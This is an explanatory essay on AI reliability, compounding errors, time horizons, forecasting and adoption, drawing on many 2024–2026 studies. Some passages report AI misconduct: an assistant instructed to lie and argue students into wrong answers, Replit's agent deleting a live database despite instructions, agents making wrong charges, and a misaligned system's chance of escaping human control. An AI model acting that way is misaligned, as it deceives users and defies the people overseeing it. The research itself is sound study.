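A model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well the models' probabilities and readers' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In the first part of the study, 122 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o of their answers to exam or trivia questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Across all pairs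 of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher model probability 75% to 78% of the time and the higher human estimate 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that readers did not see.

In the second part, 179 people read explanations of different lengths and tones. They rated answers that included "I am not sure" as less likely to be correct. They also believed longer explanations more than shorter ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

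On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected the models to do as well as usual would look overconfident in them. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling the good answers from the bad.

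A fairly simple remedy is to match the tone of the explanation to the model's probability for its answer. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the two matched, people were noticeably better at judging whether the model's answers were right. However, they did not answer the exam questions any better themselves, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. People followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time.

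A model's written reasoning helps readers judge its answer only if they can find the flaws in that reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who noticed an error in a model's reasoning trusted it much less, while people who missed the error trusted it almost as much as they trusted sound reasoning. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion.

### Developers who thought they were faster

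All these participants were judging subjects they mostly did not know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of AI coding tools, which tested experts on their own work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the best available during the trial, which ran from February to June 2025.

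The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even at its lower end the developers were wrong about the direction. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

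The developers predicted quite well which tasks would take longest, so they were not generally bad at judging time. But a developer who has just finished a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which could make the time seem shorter, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence on that unclear. The trial measured beliefs about speed, so it is only indirect evidence that fluent output misleads people.

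The slowdown finding is out of date. In a second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit developers.

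Something similar may have affected the first trial. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, admitted holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. That makes the slowdown unrepresentative of the developers' work as a whole, but it doesn't easily explain why they misjudged the tasks they did submit. METR's account of the second trial doesn't report how much faster or slower developers believed they were on average, so we can't tell from it whether the gap between belief and measurement has closed.

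People misjudge AI outside programming too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), about 2% of people predicted they would use AI for five simple tasks, but 21% to 54% of those who did the tasks used it. Using AI did not save a significant amount of time, and people who worked without it reported less mental effort.

### Whether people learn from experience

These misjudgments may fade as people get used to AI. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, supports this view, describing how users gradually adjust their trust as they encounter a model's errors. A survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May may also show some learning. Respondents thought, on average, that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

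*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far. It reports four experiments in which people could learn from a series of conversations. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with the others. Half the students found out after each conversation whether their final answer was correct.

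In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. A comparison group saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
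|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned quickly, while those without it did not learn at all (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). But feedback also taught students to trust a good assistant, and those students were then the easiest to mislead. The same false answer convinced far more people when the assistant could argue for it in conversation than when it was given as a hint, which suggests that fluency matters.

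In the first experiment, students' trust was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. After four corrected errors, 61% still accepted the assistant's answer to a question they were unsure about. In the fourth experiment, students followed the AI 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. However, students had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first conversation, when the assistant disagreed with something they were confident about, it convinced 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

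A model that is deliberately wrong every time is an extreme case, and GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025. But the finding about feedback probably doesn't depend much on the model. People who use AI for cooking or programming often find out quickly whether it was right. People who ask about a historical event, an investment or a lawsuit may not find out for years, if ever.

### Blunders, showpieces and beliefs about catastrophe

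If people generalise about AI in this way, public debate will probably suffer. People who mostly see screenshots of chatbots telling someone to walk to the car repair shop may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, while those who mostly read about AI settling famous conjectures may assume that the same system can run a laboratory or outwit a government. The writers who argued over GPT-3's blunders in 2022 had seen the same transcripts, but most people now see different examples, and the news favours surprising ones. The forecasts for METR's trial suggest that expertise only partly protects people from this mistake.

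That account is an inference from experiments about school problems, trivia, parenting advice and computer code, none of which asked anyone how likely a catastrophe was. To get from "this chatbot is bad at arithmetic" to "AI will not cause a catastrophe", a person also needs beliefs about how fast AI will improve, what powers people will give it and who would notice a problem. A low opinion of AI's abilities may also make a person more afraid of accidents rather than complacent. Researchers could easily test the connection directly by showing randomly chosen people either a blunder or an impressive result from the same model, then asking all of them about the risk of catastrophe.

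One result from Jones and colleagues bears on a premise of the case for AI risk, that people fail to notice and correct a problem in time. After the first experiment, students rated how much they attributed the assistant's false statements to honest error and how much to an instruction to mislead. Those whose assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations rated the two explanations almost equally, with 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for deception. They had noticed that the assistant was unreliable, but they couldn't tell that somebody had told it to deceive them.

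## How small gains in reliability produce sudden gains in ability

In a short conversation, few people would notice the difference between a model that gets 99% of things right and one that gets 99.9% right. In a job with 500 steps, the 99% model almost always fails and the 99.9% model usually succeeds. The success rate on long jobs can therefore rise sharply while scores on short questions barely move.

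### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of how the earlier steps went. If a single mistake ruins the task, then

chance of finishing = *p*^*n*

To find the length of task that the model finishes half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

*n* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Steps finished half the time | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
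|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it.

An evaluator who used only 500-step tasks would see almost no progress as a model's reliability per step rose from 90% to 99%, although the model would be making a tenth as many mistakes. Even at 99%, five attempts at a task would all fail about 97% of the time. Another tenfold reduction in mistakes, to 99.9% reliability, would raise the success rate from 0.7% to 61%.

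Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy gains that look small on a short test can let a model complete much longer tasks. Critics of language models often use this arithmetic to argue that errors accumulate until any long task fails, and Sinha and colleagues point out that LeCun reasoned from similar assumptions in 2023. The critics are right if the error rate is fixed, because the chance of success then falls towards zero as tasks get longer, but developers keep lowering the error rate.

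### Adding up five-letter words

To test this, they designed a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. Even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had a wrong total within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

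The models' accuracy also fell as a run went on, contrary to the assumption that every step is equally risky. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models did well with a long record if it was correct, but wrong totals still made them less accurate. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue text in keeping with what came before, and the most likely continuation of many wrong totals is another wrong total.

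Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. Leaving the models' earlier reasoning out of the record may also have helped.

They then measured how many numbers a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not get past six, while its reasoning counterpart R1 handled more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the chance of an error was the same at every step, Gemini made about one error every 540 steps and GPT-5 about one every 9,750. Their per-step accuracies would then be 99.81% and 99.99%, a small difference that let GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long.

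The task was artificial because nobody needs a language model for sums that a calculator does perfectly. More importantly, a wrong total counted as failure even if the model could have corrected it later. In real work, an agent can often go back and fix a mistake.

The formula also covers agents that correct their own errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps, instead of 69. Learning to check its work can therefore help an agent as much as making 90% fewer errors. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with runs by a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Agents still struggled where they got no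 clear feedback, presumably because they had no good way to notice their errors.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Few real jobs come with a list of steps that one can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in minutes of human working time instead, using the data behind METR's time horizons. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each of those minutes, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute that passes. If *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, then

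chance of success = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily complete a two-day job. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

When Ord wrote, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. His formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for that agent. METR had measured 15 minutes, which is close for such noisy data. By the same formula, an agent's 99% horizon is about 1/70 of its 50% horizon, and its 99.9% horizon is about 1/700.

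Time horizons have grown very quickly since then. The GPT-5 figure in the table below comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* report other METR estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | CivAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | Ord |
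| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 5.9 hours | Metavert |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Metavert |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | Metavert |

METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, because it had few tasks that the newest models could not do. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

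Under Ord's formula, the same progress can raise success rates much more on long tasks than on short ones. If an agent's horizon grew from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 16 hours, its success rate would rise from 74% to 96% on one-hour tasks and from 9% to 71% on eight-hour tasks.

The formula is more reassuring about plans that have to work the first time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 14 minutes. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach 16 hours. A misaligned system with only one chance to escape human control might need that kind of reliability, but a criminal who can keep trying does not. So misuse could become dangerous some years before a machine's secret plan is likely to succeed.

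### Whether the risk stays constant

Ord has since changed his mind about an agent's risk of failure being constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. If that is right, agents complete long tasks more often than the half-life formula predicts.

Zhao objects that METR's curves can't establish this, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing, but only a 10% chance for a hard one. Its average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, well above the 25% that the half-life formula predicts for two hours.

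one hour: (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5

two hours: (0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 0.41

The agent's risk of failure stays constant within each task. It seems to drop over time because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the attempts still running are mostly on easy ones.

METR's data suggest that tasks do differ this much. A GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that the agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length.

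Researchers can learn more by running each task more than once and counting how often two runs of the same task both succeed. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found that, for five leading models in the older version, the risk of failure did not seem to decline within tasks and might even rise. But the test depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the result for the newer version depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. To settle the question, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

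In judging danger, the uncertainty matters most when someone extrapolates. The formula works tolerably for comparing a two-hour task with a four-hour one, but it is too uncertain to use for calculating an agent's chance of completing a year-long secret plan.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden gains well before there were useful agents. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply. Wei and colleagues warned that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. This alarmed people worried about AI risk, since a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

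Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and the grader accepts it only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 99% it scores 95%. If the grader gave credit for each correct digit, the model would appear to improve steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit, the gains looked much less abrupt.

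A sharp rise in a score need not come from a sharp change inside the model. But outside tests, there is often no partial credit. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number can go to a stranger. The owner of a computer network cares whether an attack works, and an exploit that is 95% correct may do nothing at all.

The dispute is more useful for forecasting. If evaluators can measure something that improves smoothly, such as the error rate per step, they can predict an ability while its all-or-nothing score is still zero. They also have to know how many steps the task has, how many errors the model can repair, and whether any step is much harder than the others. This is easy for a multiplication problem but requires a lot of guessing for an attack on a power company.

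### A disappointing launch

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a fault in the software that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. The fault made the answers worse than they should have been, and many users asked for the previous model back. Many people concluded that AI had reached a plateau, but the journalist Garrison Lovely disputed this at the time.

Measurements of long tasks already supported Lovely's view. GPT-5's time horizon was slightly ahead of METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. In September, Sinha and colleagues published their finding that GPT-5 managed five times as many steps as the next-best model. But people who asked it ordinary questions had little chance to notice the improvement, because earlier models already answered most of these well. Within six months Opus 4.6 had a horizon about five times as long as GPT-5's, and by the following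 autumn AI systems were proving famous conjectures.

The pessimists were right that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled, though most of them had no way of knowing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to figures OpenAI has since published. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

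### What forecasters missed

If progress comes in jumps, people should have trouble predicting it. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked 169 people about AI and other global risks. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

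The medal is weaker evidence of a sudden gain in ability than it seems. OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond any system. If they had solved one fewer, they would have missed gold with almost the same ability, and forecasters would have looked more accurate.

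The forum comment *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from o3's 80% horizon of 20 minutes, allows three doublings for nine months of progress, and arrives at 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. A reply objects that such a calculation is easy to adjust once one knows the answer. The objection is fair, because the commenter chose a faster doubling time for mathematics and added six months for unreleased models.

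Trends are still worth taking seriously. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend on each question. They also did not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that move slowly. Their accuracy had no clear relation to how much they feared a catastrophe, so we can't use these results to decide whose fears to trust.

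Forecasters did better in a later survey. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, made predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
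| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but worse on some of the results that matter most for risk. They underestimated the hacking score by 20 points, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which is unrelated to how smoothly the ability improves. Still, it seems much easier to predict a score than to predict what a model with that score will be able to do in the world.

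### A sharp bend in one curve

In November 2026, OpenAI released evidence of a change in pretraining, an early stage of building a language model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code, and argued that the industry should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

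*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Such small numbers also compound. If they are natural logarithms per token, a year at the old rate multiplies the probability the model gives an average 100-token passage by about nine, and a year at the new rate would multiply it by about six million. The model's ability does not grow in proportion, and it has proved difficult to work out how much it does grow. Mowshowitz reprints a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

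There are less dramatic explanations for the bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the speed comes from catching up and should not last. Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes more modestly that pretraining still has room to improve, which seems safe on any of these accounts.

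The trend at Anthropic is similar but harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

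The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If reasoning explains both speedups, each company has sped up once, and nobody should expect a series of further doublings.

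### Steady indexes and sudden abilities

Broad measures of ability have risen more evenly than the loss has fallen. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score sped up once, in September 2024, and the score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration in three of four measures, all of them weighted towards programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gives models only five tries to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

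Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and investment.

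It is not yet clear why OpenAI's loss bends so sharply while the indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative suggestion that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. A better base model that gained less from reasoning could then get an ordinary score. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes the related point that, for Anthropic's models, loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

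A steady index is no guarantee against surprises, because of how researchers build one. In the statistical model behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, each AI system has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If *a* is 1 and the ability index rises at a constant rate from three points below a question's difficulty to three points above it, the chance of answering that question correctly goes from 5% to 95%. About half of that increase comes in the middle third of the time.

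Extending the trend line is easy, but predicting when a particular ability will arrive also requires an estimate of its difficulty, which researchers usually base on models that have already succeeded at least some of the time. Hacking competitions provide plenty of such results. If no model has ever managed an attack, researchers can at best test its steps separately, run each test often enough to detect a success rate of 1% or 2%, and treat even a rate that low as a warning.

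## Unreliability as a brake on the use of AI

Institutions that could lose lives or a lot of money through a mistake usually want to see a system work dependably before they trust it with anything important. While an evaluator might treat even a 2% success rate at a new kind of attack as a warning, a hospital may turn down a system with a 98% success rate because the failures would affect patients. On this view, AI systems' errors make catastrophe less likely by keeping the systems out of the places where they could do the most damage.

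Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the strongest modern case that unreliability slows the use of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will take decades to spread. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

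### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change the world). A very capable model has little power until somebody connects it to something. They expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely and put little trust in alignment, but they think people can limit the power that AI systems get. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Of the four premises in the case for AI risk, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the one about access.

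Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to be given access slowly because their reliability improves slowly. The program AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours, which was possible because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and that driving produced better data. This took more than two decades because every round put people on the road at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap" and expect it wherever errors have serious consequences and the work can't be simulated well.

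Even a reliable technology can take a long time to change how people work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models with an example that is less reassuring than they intend. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. These hospitals had already adopted the tool when they found out how poorly it worked.

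Unreliability also doesn't restrain criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval and can often tolerate failure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and would defend against misuse with measures like email filters and better-protected networks instead of relying on the model to refuse.

### Measuring reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the gap, using criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 tasks from τ-bench, where they play an airline's customer service agent. Each agent tried each task five times.

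The researchers wanted to separate reliability from accuracy. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose one agent succeeds at each task in four runs out of five, while another always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 0.36 and the second has a perfect 1. An airline could give the second agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check all of the first agent's work.

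| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions and costs across repeated runs | Low in all models; small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but many still did worse after rewording |
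| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results | Average confidence became more accurate; on GAIA, newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Newer models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

Accuracy rose a great deal in 24 months, but the overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA.

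The slow rise partly reflects how the score works. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. If a better model succeeds half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, even though most users would call that progress. Most models were also close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for improvement. But the trouble with rewording is hard to dismiss, because a customer who writes "end my plan" expects the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription".

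Institutions also need evidence that a system is reliable, which is slow to gather when failures are rare. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 uses would require about 30,000 consecutive uses without a failure. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that the reliability an agent needs depends on who acts on its output. An agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of its tasks may be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. Errors therefore limit unsupervised use much more than use in general. The safety this provides depends on how carefully people review, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a person who must approve every decision tends to end up approving them without scrutiny.

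### The brake at work

If errors hold back the use of AI, agents should do worse at whole jobs than their exam results suggest. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with projects that working professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. More than 250 experts helped build the collection, which covers 55 fields from law to manufacturing. One task is to cut a running cheetah out of one video and put it into another, matching the movement and colours. Yiyou Sun, who led the work at Berkeley, said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

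The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24% of the public tasks, though it had scored 82% on a well-known test of command-line work. It completed none of the 38 hardest tasks, and no other system completed more than one. Codex completed 38% of the easiest tasks, and its average score on them was 65% with partial credit. That partial work might be valuable to a professional who could finish the job, but it would not be valuable to a manager hoping to do without the professional.

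Sun and colleagues examined the tasks that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 failed, and found that about three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because the agent lacked specialised knowledge. Many of these failures were therefore not lapses in reliability as such, since an agent that doesn't know how architects use their software will presumably fail every time. The reason for a failure makes no difference to an employer, but it affects how long such failures will limit the use of AI, because developers can train a model on knowledge it lacks. Sun and colleagues note that progress in a field tends to speed up once researchers have a good automatic test for it, and their work now provides one for each of 55 fields. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

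The quality of AI work is a further obstacle to its use. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that someone could use it without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50% for tasks of any length.

Programmers, however, have widely adopted AI even though it still makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues say this is because a person reviews and approves the code before it takes effect.

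The test results help explain why AI has not replaced most professionals. They are weaker evidence that companies withhold dangerous access from AI, because a company can keep its staff and still give an agent broad access to its systems. Replit's coding agent, for instance, deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to touch it.

### Research inside the laboratories

AI companies have the least reason to wait for reliability when they use models for their own research. They don't need a customer's consent to use a new model, their staff are good at spotting its mistakes, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. If AI made AI research much faster, capabilities could also advance too fast for institutions that are supposed to have decades to adapt.

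A small calculation shows why errors do so little to discourage use here. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. Trying the agent saves time on average whenever

chance of success × 3 hours > 20 minutes

which means any success rate above 11%. Now suppose that one failure in ten slips past the check and leaves the team 100 hours worse off than if a person had done the task. The agent then has to succeed about 80% of the time to be worth using. (The times are invented.) Hospitals and banks are in the second situation, and much of AI research is in the first.

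OpenAI's researchers are handing more of their work to coding agents, as one would expect if failures caused them little trouble. During 2026 they gave the agents longer and more complex tasks, and success rates generally rose, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Those rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI points out. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rise may partly reflect better choices of task.

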